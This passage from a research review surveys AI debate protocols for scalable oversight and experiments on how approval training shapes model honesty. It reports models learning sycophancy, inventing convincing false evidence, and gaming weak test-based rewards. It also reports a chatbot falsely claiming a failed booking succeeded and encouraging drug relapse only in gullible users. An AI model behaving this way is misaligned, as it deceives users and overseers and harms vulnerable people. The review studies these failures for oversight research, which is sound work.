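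Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A computer can quickly prove that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater nevertheless claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could always tell which one could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor. Much of modern cryptography relies on factoring such numbers being infeasible.

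Suppose a number is the product of two different secret primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. If the judge can have ten of them checked, the false one goes undetected 99% of the time. An honest argument made of 1,000 true claims would pass every time. A judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or dishonest would be only 50.25% confident that it was honest after ten successful checks. To have a 95% chance of finding the false claim, the judge would need to have 950 claims checked.

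Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor proves little. They were more troubled by physics questions, such as one about icebergs, where they saw no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. They give a general method for building obfuscated arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions for the wrong answer to follow.

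Honest arguments can also be long. Two honest physics arguments already had around 30 claims each when less than half of each had been written, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. If 30 claims each have an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 74%.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or if it would remain correct unless it had many flaws. They believe many important decisions lack such an argument. For example, an expert may be right to feel 90% confident because of long experience, yet be unable to explain the reasons in steps a layperson could check.

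### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob either accepts the argument or points to one step, and the judge examines only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by going through the steps himself. Even unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because she has to write down every step and so can't hide the error in one she leaves out.

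The honest side can provably win with computation that grows only slightly faster than the length of the argument, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computation. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the argument's length. The basic theorem assumes that the judge is always right about a single step and that the debaters can predict the judge's verdict.

A second theorem covers judges whose verdicts vary at random. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study because of a methodological flaw and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob objects, the raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can make the result more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority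 outcome.

The number of judgments grows with the square of K, which measures how strongly small changes in the raters' probabilities can affect the final answer. For K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, so the "constant" in the theorem is far too large to be practical.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem only helps if a complete argument that a human could check is short enough to write down. A programming model, for example, would have to explain why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

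### Making the debaters estimate where the flaw is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to breaking a claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates the probability that each subclaim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim that she thinks he has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge directly. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses points if she is wrong.

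Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, which makes his error only 0.1. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument unless she can find the flaw herself.

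A dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim. If the claim depends on all ten subclaims, he can express a 10% doubt about each and reject the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each one. So the theorem protects an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. A July 2026 revision of the paper changed the definition of stability to correct an error in the main theorem.

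An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. By contrast, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and Alice claims that a majority do. Changing the answer would require overturning a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

An honest Bob can beat false arguments on average whether or not they are stable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) suggests that stability may be necessary for useful answers but not for safety. But truth is the easiest route to approval only if true answers also win. One bad step can invalidate a mathematical proof, so an honest debater who relies on one may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

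The theorem assumes that the human judge is right about the final small claim and that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim in her argument. It guarantees good results on average over many questions, so it can fail on a particular one. The bound on the honest Bob's computing also grows by a factor of eight with each subclaim in a round, so three subclaims multiply it by 512 and ten by more than a billion. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him, because the procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers.

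### How much the judge has to read

Because human attention is limited, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask in *Debate is efficient with your time* how many bits of a debate the judge must read, where a bit is a single 0 or 1. In their protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one that doesn't follow. If the computation has a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the disputed step and 3 more for its result and two inputs. With a trillion steps, the total would rise from 23 bits to 43.

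No protocol can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit question, because the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. Reading at random saves only a few. The researchers prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are essentially those in PSPACE, the class from the 2018 theorem.

This result again assumes unlimited debaters and a judge who never misreads a step. It still shows that how much a human must read need not be the main obstacle. The difficulty is finding an opponent who can identify the right step. The researchers leave open whether the judge's work could stay this small with limited debaters.

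### Ruling out fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he also calculates from the structure, and the debate continues from that subclaim.

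Suppose Alice claims that most papers in a field support some finding. If she says two thirds do, but in fact no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or misdescribed. If Bob picks one of those papers at random, he has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If she says 50 out of 99 papers support the finding, a single error could overturn the majority. Bob can show that the argument is too fragile, and Alice loses even if she is telling the truth.

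With three layers of subclaims and ρ = 4, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running 191 debates raises that chance above 95% and requires at most 191 human judgments, one per debate. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would require 970,299 judgments.

Li and colleagues prove that this form of debate works on each question and that honesty is the best strategy for either debater, whatever the other does. The human judge must be right about the lowest-level claims. An honest Alice needs enough computing power to answer all the subclaims at each stage. Bob must analyse how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and repeat the debate enough times, but he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

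They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can access human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. With d layers, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d judgments. This supports what Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020. Under the new protocol, the dishonest factoring argument loses because it needs all its claims to be true, but an honest argument with the same structure also loses.

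In the earlier calculation about partial checking, a speaker could escape detection by choosing a lie with few false claims (a small k). Stability removes this option because it means a conclusion can be false only if a substantial share of its supporting claims are false.

All of this depends on the right rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence. For instance, if forty papers use the same faulty dataset, it is a mistake to count them as forty separate pieces of support, even if each is described accurately. Alice could then win the debate for a false conclusion without making any false subclaims.

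### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Each of these protocols ends with a judge deciding a small question. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. As with ordinary approval, the main concern is systematic error. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* gives the example of claims that play on human biases or emotions.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. Suppose the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The protocol lets Bob change the judge's answers on any set of questions up to that fraction. Alice can then win only if her argument holds under the worst set of errors Bob could choose. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, she wins exactly when such an argument exists.

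A judge's error rate depends on which questions the judge has to answer. A judge might be wrong about only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters might learn to steer the debate toward that 1%. If half of the final questions came from there, the judge would be wrong about half the time. Developers can observe which questions the debaters end up asking, but they still have to assume that the judge answers most of them correctly.

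Even a small ε may leave an honest debater with no way to win. A commenter on Irving's post pointed out that the questions relevant to one topic may be a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob could change every answer that matters to the debate. ε is also hard to measure when nobody has the correct answers. Someone suggested in the comments spending far more time and expertise on a sample of questions and comparing the results, which would at least expose errors that careful experts can avoid.

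*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical paper by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which shows that systematic errors could allow dishonest debaters to win. The paper argues that diverse juries might reduce this risk. Diversity matters because a majority vote can correct only errors that the jurors don't share. If three jurors are each wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 22% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 30%. And if each is independently wrong 60% of the time on some kind of question, voting raises the error rate to about 65%.

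### What carries over when nobody argues back

In ordinary approval training, the judge has no opponent to point out the false claim. If a lone judge questioned Alice about her count of primes, picking one half of the remaining range at random each time, the judge would have one chance in 64 of reaching the false claim about 57. With a billion numbers, the chance would be about one in a billion. The theorems that rely on Bob finding an error therefore give no reason to expect honesty from RLHF. Comparing two answers doesn't supply an opponent, because the answers compete for approval but neither is written in response to the other.

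The results about stable arguments carry over better. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob picks subclaims at random without knowing which are false, so a judge with suitable software could pick them instead. Li and colleagues also describe a 2026 paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi that proves a related result with no opponent. A single model can convince a judge with limited time if its conclusion would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments were wrong, although the steps of the computation must be fixed in advance. An ordinary rater could apply the same idea by asking for the evidence behind an answer and checking a few pieces at random. This would catch a false answer only if a good share of its evidence had to be false.

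The judge's errors carry over completely to approval training, and they probably matter more there. A debate judge has to be right about only one small claim at the end, whereas a rater has to be right about a whole answer, and training optimizes for answers that raters like. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this kind of pressure concentrates a model's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. An opponent can help by pointing out those mistakes, but only if it is better than the judge at spotting them and the judge checks what it says. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped model judges only in pairings that met both conditions.

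## Experiments that train models on a judge's approval

When a model has no opponent, what it learns depends on which answers the judge prefers. Researchers have studied these preferences directly and also trained models on them to see whether accuracy rises with approval.

### How much agreement is worth

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But people also preferred the more truthful answer when everything else was equal, and no single feature changed an answer's chance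 of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

For each of 266 misconceptions, they also compared a persuasive answer that endorsed it with one that corrected it. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and the workers could not look anything up.

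Optimising for this reward model's scores had mixed effects. Reinforcement learning made Claude 2 more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to what the user liked. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers, a simpler way to optimise for the same scores, made a related model less likely to repeat users' mistakes.

Sycophancy can begin before approval training, so finding it in an assistant does not by itself show that approval training caused it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already favoured an answer suggested in the prompt, more so when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without naming another. Every model with later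 training gave in to such objections more often, including some that had been trained to imitate example answers but not yet on anyone's preferences. When the objection did name another answer, most of these later models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones.

### When training makes agreement more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when approval training increases agreement with false beliefs. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let p be the chance that the model agreed with the false belief before training. Let w be the average weight of the agreeing answers divided by the average weight of the correcting ones. After training, the chance of agreement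 is

pw ÷ (pw + 1 − p).

Agreement becomes more common if w is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. If w is 1.5, a model that originally agreed 20% of the time ends up agreeing 27% of the time, but one that originally agreed 1% of the time rises only to 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears for a model that is confident of the truth whatever the user believes. Strong enough training can still overcome this confidence. A w of 100 would raise the chance of agreement from 1% to 50%, and w can grow quickly when developers optimise harder for a reward that favours agreement.

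Whether w is above 1 depends on both how often and how strongly judges prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction because the error is glaring. Under light training, the result depends on the average log-odds of preferring agreement, which is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. The learned reward is therefore higher for correction, even though most raters preferred agreement in nine comparisons out of ten.

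Shapira and colleagues tested which answers public reward models favour when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question or disputes the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of N answers made a model more sycophantic as N grew. Correcting the user was the better route to approval on most questions, and there the same procedure made the model more truthful.

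### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Agreeing with the user is only one way to win approval for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues trained models with RLHF on two tasks, then asked people to check the answers to see whether the models had learned to make wrong answers seem right.

In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers started from Llama 2, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and tried two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different chatbots. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote short Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that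 problem, about 34 per problem.

The human judges were 35 experienced readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positives, before and after RLHF |
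|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly improved in any of the three. The paper's abstract reports that false positives rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, judges became 59% and 62% more likely to accept a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

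The judges also put in at least as much effort after the model's training. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the model's training.

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training its inventions were more plausible and it contradicted itself less often. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, which the judge cited as proof. In the programming task, the trained model wrote more tangled code, so judges relied on their tests instead of reading it. One of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's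 attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a judge tried.

The programming reward probably encouraged this. Wen and colleagues did not have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because judges in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.59, almost as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). The rule was also completely predictable, so the model lost no reward for faults that the two tests missed.

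When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less. Approval rose only slightly, and in one task it fell. The model trained on the reading task had learned to choose the right option but not to explain it, so its arguments often left judges unsure even when its answer was correct.

### A dispute over what the models could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this result may come from bugs in the training setup. They had planned to build on the experiment but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of the reading questions. The training code had cut every story to 482 tokens, so most questions were impossible to answer from what remained.

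The reward model received even less information. Its input included the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the missing story.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, switched to a model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time, reward and accuracy rose together.

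This is only a partial test of the original findings. It did not include repeating the reading task with the other reward model or retraining a model on the programming task. It also included no new study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing, which can happen even when a model is right more often.

The missing text cannot fully explain the reward hacking either. When Chandna and colleagues cut the same text in their new setup, accuracy was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Something else in the original setup, perhaps the older model or the lack of a reasoning step, must have contributed.

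The original researchers replied that popular training software often truncates long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time cannot check a long text against every answer. They maintain that the models learned to mislead without anyone intending it, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as intended.

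Their argument about limited time is a reasonable defence of using a poorly informed judge, but not of withholding most of the story from the model that has to answer. That model was like the chatbot asked when the village bridge was built, except that it could not answer "I don't know". It had to pick an option and defend it to a judge who could not check the defence, so training could make its arguments more convincing but hardly more accurate. The reading result is therefore good evidence that approval training can make a model argue more convincingly for a guess, but weak evidence that such training makes a model abandon a correct answer it already has.

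In the repeated experiment, both the model and its judge had the story, and training the model on the judge's approval led to more correct answers. The reply about checking predicts this result, at least when the judge can compare the answer with the evidence.

The programming result is harder to attribute to missing information. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and left the rest complete, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The model usually had the whole problem but could not solve it. It could write a program that passed two easy tests, which earned the same reward as a correct solution.

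### What two reward models taught

*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, from October 2026, measures how much of a gain in reward reflects better answers. The researchers trained small Qwen and Llama models, each with a Qwen reward model in some runs and a Llama one in others. As a stand-in for true quality, they used the average score of two larger reward models. The share of the gain that quality does not support is

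1 − (rise in quality ÷ rise in reward).

The unsupported share is the part of the gain in reward that is not matched by a gain in quality, so if reward rises by 2 standard deviations and quality by 1, the share is half. By the end of training, it was 41% and 43% for the two Qwen models and 61% and 66% for the two Llama models. Quality levelled off but hardly declined. In one run, the share rose from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600, so the early gains in approval came mostly from real improvement and the later gains mostly from other things.

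The researchers then asked the models factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, laws, novels and other things that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". An honest model would say it could not verify them.

| Model | Reward model | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
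| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen reward model scored answers that confidently invented details higher than answers that admitted uncertainty, and the models trained on it invented details almost every time. They had already done so in most cases before this training, so it mainly strengthened an existing tendency.

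The Llama reward model changed behaviour much more. Models trained on it rarely invented details, but they also stopped answering ordinary questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Agarwal and colleagues saw something similar in their programming models.

Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons, and both predicted the preferred answer in new comparisons 79.8% of the time. But one led models to bluff, while the other led them to deflect. Two reward models can therefore match a judge's past verdicts equally well and still score an unverifiable claim differently.

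Sycophancy persisted in every model but did not grow. An answer that followed a user's wrong suggestion got about the same reward as one that did not, although its quality score was much lower. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to a w close to 1, which leaves sycophancy about as common as before. Training may preserve an error that the reward model does not penalise, and it makes the error more common if the reward model scores it above the correct answer.

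Reward models trained on more comparisons were harder to exploit. When the researchers picked the best of 64 answers instead of retraining the model, the unsupported share of the gain fell from 42% with 5,000 comparisons to 17% with 80,000.

The trained models and the reward models they learned from all had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. AI models replaced human judges throughout, from choosing the better answers for the training data to assessing the final results. The exact percentages may not carry over to large models with human judges.

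### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

The same researchers tested whether occasional checks could correct the reward. They audited a random share of the Qwen model's answers while it trained on the Qwen reward model. Each audited answer received its quality score instead of the ordinary reward, minus a penalty if the ordinary reward exceeded that score by more than a set tolerance. The researchers varied the audit rate and the penalty size but kept their product constant, so the expected penalty was the same in each condition. Deterrence theory predicts that these conditions will work equally well.

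| Answers audited | Size of fine | How often AI judges preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |
| All | None | 75.7% |

Rare audits with large penalties were barely better than no audits. Overall, the judges' preference rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and the further gain at 20% was small compared with the variation between training runs.

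A training algorithm adjusts the model after seeing what happened to a batch of answers, whereas the offender in deterrence theory weighs the expected fine before acting. In each batch of 512 answers, a 2% audit rate meant about ten audits and a 20% rate about a hundred. The researchers set the tolerance so that about a tenth of the original model's answers would exceed it. Early in training, the 2% rate therefore produced about one very large fine per batch, and the 20% rate about ten moderate ones. When fines are this few and large, a handful of answers can dominate each adjustment.

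Frequent audits also help by replacing more of the flawed reward with the quality score. To separate this from the effect of fines, the researchers audited 5% of answers without fining any. The judges then preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time, compared with 70.9% with fines, so most of the benefit of auditing at that rate came from the fines. The researchers did not make this comparison at a 20% audit rate, where the quality scores may matter more.

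They also audited answers that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. These targeted audits raised the preference rate to 73.1% but covered 8.2% of answers, so the benefit per audit was about the same as with random checks. Slightly more answers than expected fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit. This could be an early sign of evasion, but the difference from random audits was small enough to be due to chance.

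### Why users' ratings differ from paid annotators'

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on their users' ratings. Their doubts are about training on verdicts from paid annotators.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a chatbot tries to book a ticket, but its booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to give a poor rating when told about the error. After a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had not tried to book anything.

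Unlike the reading model with its shortened stories, this chatbot could see the error message, so it had the facts. Training still made it less truthful, because users could not see the message and disliked hearing about it. Williams and colleagues also used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot then stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it began asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. A fact-checker would not catch this, because the question contains no false claim.

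In another scenario, users asked for support with harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. Only 2% of them rated encouragement highly, and those users' messages contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training.

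This kind of targeting is possible because the person who chats with the model also rates it. Suppose encouragement raises approval by 0.5 for 2% of raters and lowers it by 0.5 for everyone else. Encouraging everyone would change average approval by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48, while encouraging only the 2% would raise it by 0.01. When a paid annotator judges the answer instead, the model usually has no information about that annotator, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Williams and colleagues note an exception when annotators hold the conversation themselves, because their messages can reveal what they like.

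People may also be worse at judging answers to their own questions. A user whose question rests on a misconception is likely to favour an answer that shares it, while an independent annotator may not hold it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy. The crowd workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment were independent annotators, so users who held the misconceptions might have rewarded sycophancy more often than they did.

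Williams and colleagues simulated users with AI models that were told how to react. Their results show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how often real people would give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Meta with real users, who could mark a chatbot's message with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it some weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

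With the larger of two weights, hearts became 28% more common, but only rose from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages. The score from a helpfulness reward model trained on data from paid annotators fell by 16%. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. The chatbot became more cheerful and said "bye" up to four times as often, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation.

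Han and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot became less truthful, but they found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users gave hearts to answers they believed were correct. Any preference users had for accuracy would therefore have had little effect on the training.

Paid annotators follow guidelines and rate whatever the developer gives them, so their verdicts depend less on mood and on who chooses to respond. Those verdicts can still be unreliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and explain why. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They did not report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of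 the original choices were weakly held, though it does not show that they were wrong.

Wu also trained reward models on preference data after randomly reversing some of the verdicts. Reversing 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. As the share of reversed verdicts grew, the reward model's scores depended more on the length of the answers. Even random annotator mistakes can therefore push a reward model towards a preference unrelated to truth.

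## Debate experiments with people as judges

In most of the training experiments, nobody pointed out a model's mistakes to the judge. Debate experiments add a second model that argues for the other answer. They use human judges to test whether Irving and colleagues were right that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### How the experiments work

Researchers take a question with a known answer and pair the correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They assign each answer to a debater and tell both debaters to win. The debaters are usually copies of the same language model, so neither is more skilled. After a few rounds of argument, a judge who does not know the correct answer picks one of the two. Judge accuracy is the share of cases the judge gets right, and guessing would give 50%.

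To measure the effect of having an opponent, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and responds to questions about it. They assign the consultant the correct answer in half of the sessions and the wrong one in the other half, and don't tell the judge which it is defending.

As Carro and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about stories. In 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Michael and colleagues, reported that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Its debaters could read the story but its judges could not, an arrangement called information asymmetry. Both results came from human debaters. When Michael and colleagues used language models instead, they found no benefit.

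### A hidden story and verified quotes

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from using models as debaters. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, and argued about science fiction stories that the judges never saw, each around 7,000 tokens long. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time. Consultants could write 300 words per round, so judges read about the same amount in debate and consultancy.

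Debaters and consultants could quote the story. Software marked each quote as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotes.

The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. In the final test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a separate set of 24 questions. Asking the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

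Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all the wrong verdicts. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that would have proved them wrong. When no contrary evidence came up, the judge could not tell whether none existed or the consultant was hiding it.

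In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. In 67% of the failed debates, the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotes, which was the most common problem. Better debaters might therefore make judges even more accurate.

### What happens as the speakers become more persuasive

To test this, Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of varying skill from four language models. One method was best-of-N selection, in which a model without access to the story picked the most convincing of N versions of each argument. This selects for approval without using the correct answers.

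The debaters then played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, because people could not have judged so many debates. The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. A debater rated R₁ should beat one rated R₂ with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, the gap between its two ratings predicts how often the judge will be right. A gap of 100 points predicts 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 predicts 76%.

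Nearly all the debaters did better when arguing for the correct answer, and the gap was larger for the more persuasive ones. When the researchers had each model debate a copy of itself on new questions, judge accuracy rose with the model's overall rating. In debates with arguments selected from 16 attempts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided.

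Selecting for persuasiveness had the opposite effect in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that incorrect consultants gained more from selection than correct ones, and judge accuracy fell. As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge hears equal numbers of correct and incorrect consultants, and accepts 85% of the correct answers and 45% of the incorrect ones. The judge is right 70% of the time. If selection raises those acceptance rates to 90% and 65%, accuracy falls to 62.5%, although both kinds of consultant have become more persuasive.

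Selecting for approval made judges less accurate when they heard one side and more accurate when they heard both. The experiment therefore supports both the argument that approval rewards convincing errors and the reply that persuasive arguments tend to be true once there is an opponent.

Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones, which left the incorrect consultants more room to improve. But the debaters came from the same models, and selection helped the correct side more in debate. The most likely reason for the difference is that only debaters face an opponent. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotes, and an honest debater can usually find better quotes.

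The evidence for these trends comes mostly from AI judges. In a smaller test with people, judges were less accurate with two weaker debaters than with GPT-4-Turbo, as the theory predicts. However, they were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, even though AI judges had rated one 139 points higher than the other, so people and models seem to differ in what persuades them. A weaker model may also understand the story less well, which would lower accuracy for reasons other than persuasiveness.

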